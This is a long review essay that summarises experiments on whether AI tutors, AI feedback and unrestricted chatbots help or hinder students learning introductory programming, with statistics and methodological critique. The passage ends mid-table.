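Access to a tutor helps students less if they cannot judge its answers. In *The Widening Gap*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) watched 21 CS1 students at a small US university write a C++ program that reports whether a list contains more positive or more negative numbers. The students had 35 minutes and could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the user types. They thought aloud while a device tracked their eyes.

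Almost all of them (20) finished, but ten had difficulty managing their own problem-solving, for example by working on the wrong problem or sticking with a solution that could not work. They took an average of 23 minutes, compared with 12 for the others. They also accepted more of Copilot's suggestions (34% against 25%) and often had to rework or delete what they had accepted.

One student asked ChatGPT for instructions without the full answer. ChatGPT gave both, and the student read the first instruction, scrolled down and copied the code, then asked the researcher how a loop stops. This student eventually passed every test. Another said "I gave up too soon. I am a failure" during the task, copied much of the solution, and said afterwards that ChatGPT had helped validate their own problem-solving. Prather and colleagues call this an illusion of competence. Students with lower course grades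 and those who expressed more self-doubt tended to have more of these difficulties.

The study could not measure everything its title implies, because it had no comparison group working without AI. Most of the difficulties had also appeared in the earlier study it replicated, which predated these tools, and weaker students would probably have taken longer anyway. The sessions do show that AI left the gap in place and hid it, since a teacher who saw only the submissions would have found 20 working programs.

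Later experiments that measured learning had similar results. *Examining the Usage of Generative AI Models in Student Learning Activities* (Chen, 2025) describes a controlled experiment with 24 undergraduates. Beginners relied heavily on ChatGPT to finish tasks, often without learning from them, while more experienced students used it more selectively. Students who relied on ChatGPT too much and those who hardly used it both tended to learn less.

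Yi and colleagues ran a larger trial with 318 university students, 81 of whom studied a Python topic that was new to them. They gave two-thirds of the students GPT-4o to use while studying and doing an assignment, and then everyone took an exam without it. In the Python group, 28 of the 54 students with AI mostly adopted its answers with little thought and gained little over students without AI. Those who tried a problem first or questioned the AI's reply did better on the exam. Students with more prior knowledge were more likely to work this way. Students from middle- and high-ranking universities were also more likely to do so, by 32 percentage points, than those from low-ranking ones.

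When Yi and colleagues accounted for these habits, the link between prior knowledge and exam scores in Python shrank by about a third. This suggests that teaching students how to use AI could reduce part of the gap. But the students weren't randomly assigned these habits, and those who try first may be stronger students. The Python groups were also small, and the one that checked the AI's replies had only five students.

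Less confident students used one AI tutor for mathematical proofs more than their classmates did, so low confidence does not always keep students from asking for help. The harder problem is that a student who doubts her own attempt has less reason to defend it against a fluent reply, even when it was nearly right.

Money is less of a barrier to getting help in first programming courses than it once was. *LLMersion* (2026) puts a chatbot subscription at $20 a month, or $1,200 over five years, which is too much for some students. But the free chatbots in the Tartu tests mostly scored above the student average, and a course tutor gives everyone in the class the same model. The inequality then shifts to differences between colleges. In a survey reported by the technology publisher O'Reilly, 62% of instructors at minority-serving institutions (US colleges that enrol many students from minority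 groups) said they lacked the resources to use generative AI effectively, compared with 43% elsewhere. Instructors at these institutions were also more likely to teach three or more courses per term (70% against 54%), which leaves them little time to set up a tutor and check its answers.

*Integrating Large Language Models and Evaluating Student Outcomes* (2025) points out that limited English is a handicap in CS1 because teaching and code are mostly in English. There is little evidence that chatbots help students with this problem, although one that can explain a loop in a student's first language ought to. In Code in Place, less fluent students were no more likely than others to use GPT-4, and access to it had no visible effect on how many of them took the exam. Among fluent students, access was associated with a clear fall in exam-taking. The result for less fluent students is somewhat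 reassuring about harm, but it provides little evidence on whether AI helps people learn across a language barrier.

### Asking people less often

Since chatbots arrived, students in several courses have asked staff fewer questions. In autumn 2022, CS50's students posted an average of 0.89 questions each on the course forum. A year later, with the Duck in place, the average had fallen to 0.28, according to Liu and colleagues. Students attended 51% of available office hours without AI and 30% with it, as reported in the 2025 workshop slides.

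The Duck probably caused some of this decline, but ChatGPT was also released between the two autumns, and students may have used it despite CS50's ban. In the summer between them, about 70 students had the Duck, yet they posted 1.1 questions each, more than students did in the autumn before it existed.

Virginia Tech's CS2 course saw a similar fall without offering any tutor of its own. Ellis, Farghally and colleagues (2026), in *Demystify, Use, Reflect, Assess (DURA)*, give totals that work out as follows:

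| Semester | Forum posts per student | Office-hours visits per student |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 1.9 | No data |
| Autumn 2023 | 2.0 | No data |
| Spring 2024 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Autumn 2024 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| Spring 2025 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Autumn 2025 | 0.8 | 3.1 |

The course first permitted LLMs in autumn 2025, when office-hour visits rose again. That semester, it also gave supervised tests more weight, let students retake them, and required students to come to office hours if they wanted to look through their marked tests. The last change alone could account for the rise. Ellis and colleagues say they cannot establish a cause without a comparison group.

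The same trend appears in other courses. *Oversight in Action* (2024) reports that students in a large introductory course at Berkeley posted less on the forum and finished homework faster after the course introduced an AI assistant. In The Stanford Daily's *A new wave of education*, a Stanford lecturer said that fewer students were coming to the evening help sessions for the first two programming courses, perhaps partly because of AI.

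Some of the questions students no longer ask teachers, such as when an assignment is due, don't need a teacher's answer. A professor quoted in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) used a tutor trained on the syllabus and received far fewer emails about course logistics.

Students may lose social support when they stop asking each other for help. *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (Hou, Muthusekaran et al., 2025) found that when classmates asked for help, students often referred them to an AI instead of helping. Some students felt increasingly isolated and less motivated as the people they relied on grew distant. Students with few friends in the class would feel this most, because asking about homework is one of the easier ways to meet people.

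Students may also learn more from live help. *Characterization and Effects of CS2 Learning with GenAI, Visualization, and Human Support* (2026) compared generative AI with human tutoring and animations of algorithms. Students felt more confident after using AI than after live tutoring, but they learned less and said they preferred live tutoring for complex topics. Their confidence may therefore keep them from recognizing when they still need a person's help.

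CS50's staff reply that AI frees them for harder problems. In Harvard Magazine's *Embracing AI* (2023), Malan says that teaching fellows spent three to six hours a week writing feedback on homework, and that students typically read it for 14 seconds or less. He hoped to move that time to classes and office hours. Replacing comments that students barely read is a sensible use of AI, and students who want to talk to someone lose nothing. But the slides from two years later show students attending a smaller share of office hours, and extra staff time there will do little for those who have stopped coming.

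Courses can instead schedule the contact. The Stanford tutorials and Code in Place's weekly sections reach every enrolled student who attends, and the volunteers in Malik and colleagues' trial offered help to students who had not asked for it. This matters most for the students who struggled in Prather and colleagues' sessions, because they had working programs and believed they understood them, so they had no reason to join a queue for help.

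## Do students learn more when a course provides an AI tutor?

In most trials, students who have an AI tutor or AI-written feedback do better on practice exercises but score about the same as other students on a later test without AI. By contrast, Bastani and colleagues found that school mathematics students who had practiced with unrestricted GPT-4 scored lower than other students once they lost access to it. A few trials of tutors designed for teaching found gains on unassisted tests. One of them, in a five-month programming course in Taipei, gave every student the same tutor and varied only the order of the practice problems.

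### The Iris trial

*The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026) reports the most direct test of a course tutor. Bassner and colleagues randomly assigned students in an introductory course at the Technical University of Munich to work on a 90-minute programming exercise with the tutor Iris, unrestricted ChatGPT, or only ordinary web resources. The researchers tested students' knowledge before and after the exercise and also measured how well they understood code.

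The task was a parallel sum, in which a program splits a list of numbers among several threads, or parts of the program that run at the same time, and then combines their results. A common mistake is to let two threads update a shared total at the same moment, so that one addition overwrites the other. The program may then give the right answer on one run and the wrong answer on the next, which makes it hard for a beginner to debug alone.

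Iris' *Study Results* reports these averages for the 275 students in the analysis:

| | ChatGPT (88 students) | Iris (91) | No AI (96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise score | 71.8% | 57.5% | 29.9% |
| Frustration | 3.13 | 3.21 | 4.09 |
| Intrinsic motivation | 2.64 | 2.82 | 2.42 |

The differences in exercise scores are large, with d = 0.76 for Iris compared with no AI and d = 1.10 for ChatGPT compared with no AI. All three groups improved on the knowledge test, and their gains did not differ significantly (p = 0.311). If the type of help had no effect, chance would still produce differences at least this large in about 31% of such trials. Code comprehension did not differ significantly either.

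Students who nearly doubled their exercise score with Iris did not learn measurably more or less than students who used a search engine, but they were considerably less frustrated.

How firmly does this rule out a benefit? With groups of 91 and 96, the standard error of an effect size is about

√(1/91 + 1/96) ≈ 0.15

and a 95% confidence interval extends roughly 0.29 in each direction. Even if the Iris and no-AI groups had gained exactly the same amount, the true effect could be anywhere between −0.29 and 0.29. Few teachers would expect more than that from an hour and a half with a tutor.

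The loss of participants adds to the uncertainty. The trial began with 452 students, and quality filters removed 177 of them, or 39%. Random assignment doesn't prevent bias if the filters removed different kinds of students from each group. For example, if weaker students without AI gave up early and were removed, while weaker students with ChatGPT finished and stayed in, the remaining no-AI group would be stronger than the others, which could hide a real gain from AI. The three final groups are similar in size, so a big imbalance is less likely, but the students in them could still differ in ability.

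The trial also lasted only one session, which is enough to measure whether help changes what students hand in and how they feel about the work, but not its effects over a semester. A student who gets past a bug with help may be able to follow the next lecture, or may start asking for hints before reading the error message. The trial had no later test, so it can't show whether either happens.

The Munich team calls unrestricted ChatGPT a "comfort trap" because students preferred it to Iris without learning more from it. The ChatGPT group's knowledge gains were not significantly lower than any other group's, so the trial does not support TUM's summary, which associates unrestricted ChatGPT with less learning. The trial also does not show that Iris motivates students more than ChatGPT does. Motivation was significantly higher with Iris than with no AI, and ChatGPT had no such advantage, but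 the difference between Iris and ChatGPT was not significant (p = 0.234).

A more practical advantage of Iris over ChatGPT is that a teacher could still see from the scores which students were struggling. Scores with Iris spread across the whole range, while those with ChatGPT bunched near the top.

### Feedback that appears after a wrong answer

Automated feedback requires less of students than a tutor does, because they submit code as usual and the software attaches an AI-written comment to the result. A course can turn these comments on and off, so researchers can check what students do after the comments stop.

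*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) summarises a trial by Zhou and colleagues with 257 CS1 students at a European university. The course had 141 C# tasks. When code failed to compile, one group saw GPT-4's explanation alongside the compiler's message, and the other saw only the compiler's message. In the second half of each module, neither group got GPT-4's explanations.

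While the explanations were on, students who received them scored higher on their final submissions, took fewer breaks, and were less prone to what the researchers call wheel spinning, or repeatedly trying a task without making progress. Almost all of these advantages disappeared on the tasks without explanations. The students did no worse than their classmates on those tasks, so there was no sign that they had become dependent on the explanations, but they had not become better at handling errors either.

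Chen, Haldar and colleagues also summarise a writing trial with 459 school students that had similar results. Students who received feedback from GPT-3.5 revised their essays more successfully (d = 0.19), but did not do significantly better on a new essay.

Pankiewicz and Baker found a benefit that lasted after the AI help ended. In their trial of 248 students, half the class received GPT-4o comments on compiler errors between a pre-test and a post-test two months apart. With the comments switched off, the students who had been getting them finished the post-test in 27 minutes, compared with 33 for the others (p = 0.007), but their scores were no better. In an earlier experiment, *Navigating Compiler Errors with AI Assistance* (Pankiewicz and Baker, 2024), students who had received hints also did better than the control group on five of the six most common error types once the hints stopped.

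Saving six minutes is useful, because a student who fixes a missing bracket quickly has more time for the actual problem. But fixing compiler errors is a narrow skill. Compiler errors come with a message and a line number, unlike faults that let a program run but produce the wrong answer.

Heickal and Lan (2026), in *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming*, studied those harder faults with 215 students in a US Python course. After a wrong submission, a student got a short hint in words, a test case meant to make the code fail, or just the autograder's verdict. The software assigned the type of feedback at random and reshuffled students between labs. For the price function whose loop skips the first item, a hint might be "Does your loop visit every price?", and a test case might be "[3, 5, 4] should give 12".

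Hints were associated with more students eventually solving the problem, with an odds ratio of 2.33. For example, if 80% of students solve a problem without hints, the odds are 80 to 20, or 4. Multiplying by 2.33 gives odds of 9.3, which corresponds to about 90% of students solving it.

Test cases had no significant association with success, partly because many of them were wrong. Only 66% exposed a real fault in the student's code, and the teacher's own solution would have failed another 24%. A beginner who trusted one of those tests could break correct code trying to pass it. All the feedback came from GPT-4o-mini, a small model that the course chose for its price, and a stronger model should make fewer such errors. A course can also prevent most of the harm by running each generated test on the reference solution before showing it to students.

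Even valid test cases did not reduce the number of further attempts. Heickal and Lan suggest that beginners don't yet know how to work backwards from a counterexample. This seems right, since a student can know that the answer should be 12 without knowing to check where the loop starts.

Heickal and Lan's results are weaker evidence than one would expect from a randomised study, because students received feedback only after a failed submission, so who received it depended partly on how they were doing. Heickal and Lan call all their findings associative. They also measured only progress on the lab problems. The course set optional practice problems without AI feedback, which could have served as an unassisted test, but Heickal and Lan report no such comparison.

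GPT-4.1 judged a sample of 442 hints and labelled 92.5% of them helpful. That figure may be too high, because in a study by Chen, Haldar and colleagues, the model rated its own feedback higher than human experts did. The human graders still preferred the model's feedback on average to feedback from nine teaching assistants, although one assistant often wrote the best comment. Poor wording is therefore probably not the main reason feedback fails to produce learning.

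Students may not read an AI tutor's feedback. In a web development course at Aalto University in Finland, half of the next attempts after a wrong first attempt came within a minute, and 93% came within five. *It's Complicated* (Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues, 2026) followed three rounds of AI feedback in this course, the last written by GPT-5.5. After longer messages, the next attempt was less likely to be correct, and students tended to make more attempts afterwards. This could be partly because a model writes more about code with more errors. Mihaylova and colleagues propose testing a limit on length, and the evidence supports little more than that.

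An earlier Aalto study, *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (2026), found that students with AI feedback solved problems faster. Results were slightly stronger when the feedback gave less guidance, but Mihaylova and colleagues caution that the differences between formats do not show that less guidance is better.

Their most worrying result is that students who had received feedback earlier in the same part of the course were less likely to solve the steps of the final project. Courses should switch feedback off if it caused this gap, but at least some of the gap probably reflects existing differences between the students, because the groups also differed on project steps that students had started before they received any feedback.

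### Animations, questions and proofs

A course can also use AI to prepare explanations before students get stuck. *AI-Generated Traces for Novice Programmers* (Noviello, Sibia and colleagues, 2026) tested short narrated animations in two introductory courses, one in Java at Delft University of Technology and one in Python at the University of Toronto Mississauga. Each animation highlights the line of code that is running and illustrates it with an analogy. For instance, a search through boxes for a bunny represents a `while` loop, which repeats until a condition stops being true. AI produced the scripts and animations, and a researcher lightly corrected them. The control group read a step-by-step explanation of the same code.

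Among 151 students at Delft, those who watched the animations scored 5.4 points higher on exercises immediately afterwards. Most of that gain came from the lesson on `while` loops. Among 961 students in Toronto, the difference was 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. Neither university found a difference on the final exam.

The Toronto result deserves more weight because participation there was compulsory. Delft students volunteered in return for a place in a prize draw, and their numbers fell from 138 for the first topic to 20 for the last. Toronto students who saw the animations reported more constructive engagement at the end of the course, but this did not show in their exam results. Both groups received a careful explanation, so the trial compared animation with text and could not show whether either is better than no explanation.

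*Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI tutors in a graduate course on mobile robots at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. The Socratic tutor replied with open questions that led students towards a solution. The other tutor checked each prompt before answering. If a prompt was vague or just asked for a solution, the tutor suggested better versions and answered only once the student had improved it. Both tutors ran on GPT-5 and had access to the course materials.

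The 66 students took tests before and after three lab sessions. In the first session, the Socratic group did clearly worse on the programming tasks, perhaps because students needed time to get used to being questioned. Learning did not differ between the groups in the first two sessions, but in the third, the Socratic group improved by 0.72 standard deviations more.

The Socratic group had scored 0.52 standard deviations lower on the pre-test, so despite its larger gain it finished only about 0.20 ahead. A group that starts low partly by bad luck tends to rise on the next test whatever the tutor does, an effect called regression to the mean. The two tests also had different formats, with written explanations before the session and mainly multiple-choice questions after it. Only one of the three sessions favoured Socratic tutoring, which is weak evidence that it works better.

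For a three-week project, 52 of the students then used a version of the chatbot without either set of rules. Those who had used the Socratic tutor were more likely to ask for explanations, even though they had considered that tutor less efficient. A tutor that changes how students use unrestricted chatbots would be useful, but these were graduate students who volunteered for payment, and beginners may not carry the habit over.

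A longer trial, with ordinary homework and exams, took place in discrete mathematics, where students learn to write proofs. Writing proofs resembles programming in that a plausible line can still be wrong. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) gave 153 students at Carnegie Mellon two AI tools. One was a chatbot instructed to withhold answers, and the other commented on proofs only after students submitted an attempt. A randomly chosen half got both tools after the first midterm exam, and the rest got them after the second.

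During that period, the early group scored 2.56 points higher on homework. On the second midterm, which students took without AI, the groups did not differ significantly. An earlier paper on the same trial, *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026), estimates that the early group scored 2.3 points lower on that exam (p = 0.134). This implies a 95% confidence interval from about −5.4 to 0.7, so a substantial gain is unlikely. The Iris trial provides weaker evidence against such a gain.

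The later group was free to use other chatbots for homework, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Nearly every trial outside a laboratory now has this problem, because students in a control group without the course's tutor rarely go without AI altogether.

Once everyone had access, each additional 100 messages a student sent to the chatbot was associated with a score 3.0 points lower on the third midterm. Use of the proof-comment tool was not associated with lower scores. Chen, Judicke and colleagues recommend against using chatbots as tutors on this basis, but their data can't support that recommendation. Students chose how much to use each tool, and those with less confidence and lower earlier marks used the chatbot more. The analysis adjusts for these differences, but not for students who turn to the chatbot because they fall behind mid-semester.

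There is still good reason to be wary of the chatbot, because a student can get much of a proof from it without technically being given the solution. Two coders judged that it followed the rule against giving answers in all 80 sessions they checked. Yet in a conversation that Chen, Judicke and colleagues reproduce, a student writes "I don't know, tell me" and receives a key step of the proof, then demands the answer and receives the next step. The chatbot keeps asking for explanations throughout.

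### The best result comes from physics

The strongest evidence for AI tutoring comes from a trial at Harvard with 194 students in an introductory physics course. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports that students learned significantly more, in less time, with a specially built tutor than in an active learning class. The class was a demanding comparison because students worked on problems together and got feedback from the teacher as they went, instead of listening to a lecture.

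In the experiment reported in the preprint *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, half the students in the course used the tutor for a lesson on surface tension while the other half went to class, and the groups then swapped for a lesson on fluid flow. Because every student experienced both methods, a keen or well-prepared student could not skew the result towards either one.

According to The Hechinger Report, Kestin gave the tutor the same activities that students did in class and the feedback notes he had planned to use there. Each student in effect went through an experienced teacher's lesson at their own speed, and the tutor was instructed to let them think and try a problem before it revealed the answer.

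This result may not carry over to programming, partly because the comparison is different. Harvard's tutor replaced a class for one lesson at a time, whereas Iris and the CS50 Duck help with exercises in a course that already has lectures. A student who uses Iris has usually seen the idea before, so the tutor has less to teach.

The prepared notes are also easier to write for physics than for programming. Students tend to misunderstand a question about surface tension in a few familiar ways, and a teacher can write a good response to each. In programming, thirty students may produce thirty different programs, several of them wrong in more than one way. Still, many beginners' errors recur every year. A teacher who has seen hundreds of loops wrongly start at position 1 could write the best explanation once and let the tutor use it whenever the error appears.

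Programming also takes longer to learn than the content of one physics lesson. A student may understand loops after an hour with a good tutor and still be unable, three weeks later, to decide whether a problem needs a loop. Harvard's trial covered only two lessons, so it provides no evidence on this slower learning. None of the programming trials above compared a tutor-led lesson with a well-taught class. Until one does, the Harvard result should count as a promising idea for teaching new concepts in CS1. In an interview that KQED republished, Kestin said he did not mean that AI should replace professors or in-person teaching.

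### What two reviews found

Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, examined 88 studies of conversational tutors in all subjects and sorted them by the strongest evidence that each one offers:

| Evidence at this level or higher | Studies (of 88) |
|---|---|
| Quality of the teaching in replies | 76 |
| Effect on the task or conversation | 27 |
| Measured learning by real people | 10 |
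| Transfer to new material, or learning that lasts | 1 |

Many of these studies set out to improve a component, such as a method for estimating what a student knows, so omitting a learning test is not always a flaw. But the table shows that little of the research addresses whether students learn. Adak and colleagues conclude that tutors can teach, depending on their structure, how students engage with them, and when and how researchers test the result.

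Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford applied a different standard in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026). They had collected 1,686 papers by the end of June 2026 and counted 52 as strong evidence of cause and effect. The number is small partly because their review was strict. Among the 868 papers added since the previous edition, 201 used a randomised or similar design, and 32 of those passed. Despite the K-12 title, much of the research on students comes from universities, and science and computer science were the most common subjects in the new papers.

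Walker and colleagues found that students tend to learn more when AI explains material or guides practice than when it produces work for them, but that neither use helps consistently. Students often enjoyed AI support without learning more from it. Similarly, when teaching assistants used AI suggestions to write feedback, they gave nearly twice as much of it and students' revisions improved, but scores on a later test did not rise significantly.

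The two reviews agree, but they are not independent because they share some trials, including the one in Taipei. Both provide little information about lasting effects. Walker and colleagues found that gains lasted up to a week in some studies, but found no evidence about longer periods.

### Which design features have evidence behind them?

The best evidence from a programming course supports choosing practice problems to suit each student. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*) tested this in a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools. All students had the same lessons and chatbot, which withheld answers until they had made a real effort. Half of the students got problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while the software chose the difficulty of each problem for the other half.

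For each student and module, the software estimates a starting level, a ceiling and a speed of learning. It updates the estimates after every problem, using the number of serious attempts and the quality of the student's conversation with the chatbot, both judged by an LLM. Changing the spacing in the code does not count as a serious attempt. Asking what a variable represents counts for more than demanding the answer. The software then simulates many possible sequences of problems and assigns the first problem from the sequence with the best predicted result.

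On a written exam without devices, students with adaptive sequencing scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the others (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.28), enough to move an average student to roughly the 56th percentile. Chung and colleagues equate the gain with six to nine months of schooling, but this conversion is based on typical yearly progress in other skills and makes a small improvement on a Python exam look larger than it is. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 participants, after exclusions for dropping out, suspected cheating and other reasons. Dropout rates did not differ significantly between the groups.

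Beginners gained 0.22 standard deviations, while students with earlier Python experience gained almost nothing. This is encouraging, since students who already know more tend to get more out of an ordinary chatbot. The adaptive group solved about as many problems as the other group but spent more time on them and made more attempts. Perhaps problems at the right level kept students working when they would otherwise have given up. The trial had no group without the chatbot, so it cannot show whether the chatbot itself helped.

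Requiring students to show mastery before moving on also has some support, though the evidence comes from mathematics. FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor* reports an experiment in which more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee practised fractions with or without an AI tutor. Half of each group had to answer three questions in a row correctly before going further. Walker and colleagues note that adding the tutor produced a significant gain on the practised material only when combined with this rule, and that a delayed test showed no significant improvement overall. The equivalent in CS1 would be to write three variants of the averaging function without an error before starting the next topic. The rule gives students a reason to understand a hint, because they will soon need it again.

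Withholding answers is the feature that most defines a course tutor, but results conflict on whether it helps students learn. In the experiment by Bastani and colleagues, a tutor that gave hints largely avoided the harm from unrestricted GPT-4. But the review by Walker and colleagues also describes a trial by Cao and colleagues with 199 US college students, in which GPT-5 either gave the answer with an explanation at once or began with encouragement and hints. Students who got the answer immediately did better on the test afterwards. The researchers recruited these students online for a study about multimedia design, so they had no course to pass and perhaps little patience for hints. Even so, the result casts doubt on the assumption that more withholding leads to more learning. Two other trials in the review found no significant benefit from making students attempt a task before using AI,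 or from offering help before they asked.

Material from the teacher may explain some of the difference. Walker and colleagues point out that the successful tutor in the Bastani experiment used guidance that teachers had supplied, while GPT-5 generated the hints in the trial by Cao and colleagues. Harvard's tutor also worked from a teacher's notes. No trial has yet isolated this feature, but instructors could easily test it by writing explanations for the ten most common errors in their course, giving them to the tutor for a random half of the class, and comparing the two halves on the next exam.

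## Does unrestricted AI use stop beginners from learning to program?

Beginners can still learn to program while using a general chatbot without restrictions, but those who have it write their code tend to learn less from an exercise than those who write the code themselves. Most of the experiments behind this answer lasted less than two hours, and they provide little evidence about whether programming students lose skills they already had.

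### Failing to learn, losing a skill and giving up

People who warn that AI harms learning often combine three claims that each need different evidence: that students who use it fail to acquire a skill, that they lose one they had (skill atrophy), and that they give up sooner when they have to work alone.

Using a chatbot could slow beginners' learning without causing skill atrophy. Suppose two groups of beginners score 20% on a test about loops and then practise for a month. The group that practises alone reaches 60%, and the group with a chatbot reaches 45%. The chatbot group has learned less, but its score has still more than doubled. To detect atrophy, researchers would have to start with students who already score 60%, let half of them use a chatbot for a semester, and check whether their scores fall further than the other half's. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner,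 2026) makes the same distinction for AI tools that help people check facts.

Giving up depends more on effort than on knowledge. A student who can trace a loop by hand may still stop after one failed attempt, so researchers have to record whether students keep trying as well as whether they succeed.

### What a student skips by delegating

A student who writes the price function alone has to recall how Python numbers the items in a list, decide where the loop starts and ends, run the code and work out why it fails. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) cites research in which people remembered material longer when they had to produce or retrieve it themselves than when the practice made success easy. If a chatbot writes the function, the student only has to read it, and she may skip even the reading. She also meets fewer errors, so she gets less practice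 in judging whether code is right, a skill she will need when a chatbot gives her a program that looks right but fails.

A student who delegates an exercise to AI also saves time, which she can spend on other exercises. *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) distinguishes between the number of topics a student covers and how well she understands each one. AI could increase the number of topics but reduce understanding, so its overall effect could be positive or negative.

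### Better code, less remembered

Bergh and Vassar's experiment at the University of New South Wales most closely resembles first-year homework. They analysed results from 55 computer science students, nearly all with a year or less of experience in C. The students had 30 minutes to complete three unfinished C functions. Twenty-nine could use ChatGPT, and 26 could use only Google, with its AI features switched off.

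The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the coding tasks, compared with 69% for the other group. All the students then answered ten questions about the tasks without seeing what they had submitted, and the ChatGPT group did worse, scoring 41% against 53%. Two days later the scores had barely changed, at 39% and 52%, which is evidence that the ChatGPT group learned less during the session rather than forgetting more afterwards.

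On one quiz question, students had to reproduce a line of their own code. Immediately after the session, 85% of those without AI did so accurately, compared with 48% of those with ChatGPT. Part of this gap reflects who wrote the code, because students who pasted in a function had not written its lines themselves. The quiz also covered general programming concepts, but students did not have to write a new program without AI, which is what a first course is meant to teach.

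The time students spent on the tasks may also explain part of the gap. Students with ChatGPT spent an average of 16 minutes on the three tasks, and the others spent 24. Bergh and Vassar say they cannot tell whether the students without AI remembered more because they thought harder or because they spent longer with the material.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar gap among people who could already program. They recruited 52 developers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, including writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. Half had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write the full solution if asked. Then everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

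Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average quiz scores of 50% with AI and 67% without, a gap of 17 percentage points. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points on the 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. The effect size was 0.74, which is large for such a short exercise. The developers with AI finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The gap was widest on debugging questions. Developers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned to debug Trio code. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment did not isolate it. The quiz came straight after the tasks and left out code writing, so it could not show whether either group would write better Trio programs a month later.

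The researchers also had trouble stopping the comparison group from using AI. In their first pilot study, about 35% of those told to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after explicit warnings. For the main study, the researchers switched to another recruitment service and checked recordings of participants' screens.

### Experiments that found no clear harm

An early experiment with much younger learners gave a more reassuring result. Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, gave 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 45 Python tasks over ten sessions. Half could use Codex to generate code from plain-English descriptions. These learners completed more tasks and scored 1.8 times as high as the others. On tests a week after training, they did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant.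 Among learners who had scored higher on a pre-test in Scratch, a programming language for children, those who had used Codex did significantly better on the later tests.

After every writing task, the learners had to modify a program by hand. This may be why Codex did no visible harm, since a child who has pasted in code for a loop has to understand it before she can change it. Both groups did the modification tasks, so the experiment cannot confirm this explanation.

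Lehmann and colleagues ran two laboratory experiments at a German university, with 107 and 69 students, most of whom had never used Python. The students spent 45 minutes on a course with 24 parts, each with an explanation, an example and an exercise. A randomly chosen group could also ask ChatGPT anything they liked. Before and after the course, everyone took a 20-question programming test without AI.

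In the first experiment, students with ChatGPT improved by 5.4 questions and the others by 4.8. In the second, the gains were 5.0 and 4.2. Neither difference was significant. After adjusting for the students' backgrounds, the 95% confidence interval in each experiment runs from about one question fewer with ChatGPT to two or three more. ChatGPT is therefore unlikely to have reduced these students' learning by more than about a fifth.

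Andleeb, Kantorski and Carver (2025), in *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming*, had 27 CS1 students at the University of Alabama alternate between working with and without ChatGPT. On the first assignment, students with ChatGPT finished in about 8 minutes on average, compared with 40 for those without it. The two groups' scores on concept questions did not differ significantly for that assignment, but students with ChatGPT scored higher for the second. The evidence is weak because students chose their own class sections, which served as the groups, and the paper lists 14 correct answers to one question from a group of 13.

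The students with unrestricted ChatGPT in the Iris trial did not gain significantly less knowledge than the other groups either.

### Two versions of a chatbot in school mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports the largest experiment that found harm, a trial in school mathematics. The trial tested unrestricted GPT-4 (GPT Base) and a version that gave hints (GPT Tutor).

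| | Grades on practice problems | Grades once AI was gone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher than without AI | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | Harm largely avoided |

These percentages are relative, so if the students who never had AI averaged 60 points on the exam, those who had practised with GPT Base would have averaged about 50. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base as a "crutch" while practising. Students with GPT Tutor more than doubled their practice grades. On the exam, they mostly avoided the loss seen with GPT Base but did not clearly outscore classmates who had practised alone.

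Besides withholding answers, the protected tutor made fewer mistakes, as Lehmann and colleagues point out. This matters in mathematics because a student who copies a wrong solution may never notice. A programming student can run the code and see it fail, so GPT Base might have done less harm in CS1. The comparison with classmates who practised alone is evidence that GPT Base users learned less, not that they lost skills they already had.

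### Students who learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite of what Bastani and colleagues found, although students in both studies used an ordinary chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned 211 Middlebury College students to be allowed AI or banned from using it. Each student had up to 35 minutes to study one of three unfamiliar topics (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. About 70% of those allowed to use AI did so.

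On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the students in the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, they scored 3.9 points higher than the others, who averaged 50.0%. They also wrote somewhat better essays that week, again without AI. Nobody had told the students about the second test, so they had no reason to revise for it.

The gain measured a week later is less certain than the immediate gain (p = 0.068 against 0.021). But students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during the immediate test, which Contractor and Reyes estimate accounts for about a fifth of the immediate gain. Leaving out students who admitted breaking the rules cuts that effect from 0.28 standard deviations to 0.15. No one broke the rules in the second session, so the smaller gain there is probably the better guide.

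### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what people had to do, how long they spent on it and what they were paid for.

| | Task | Time spent | Payment | Result without AI |
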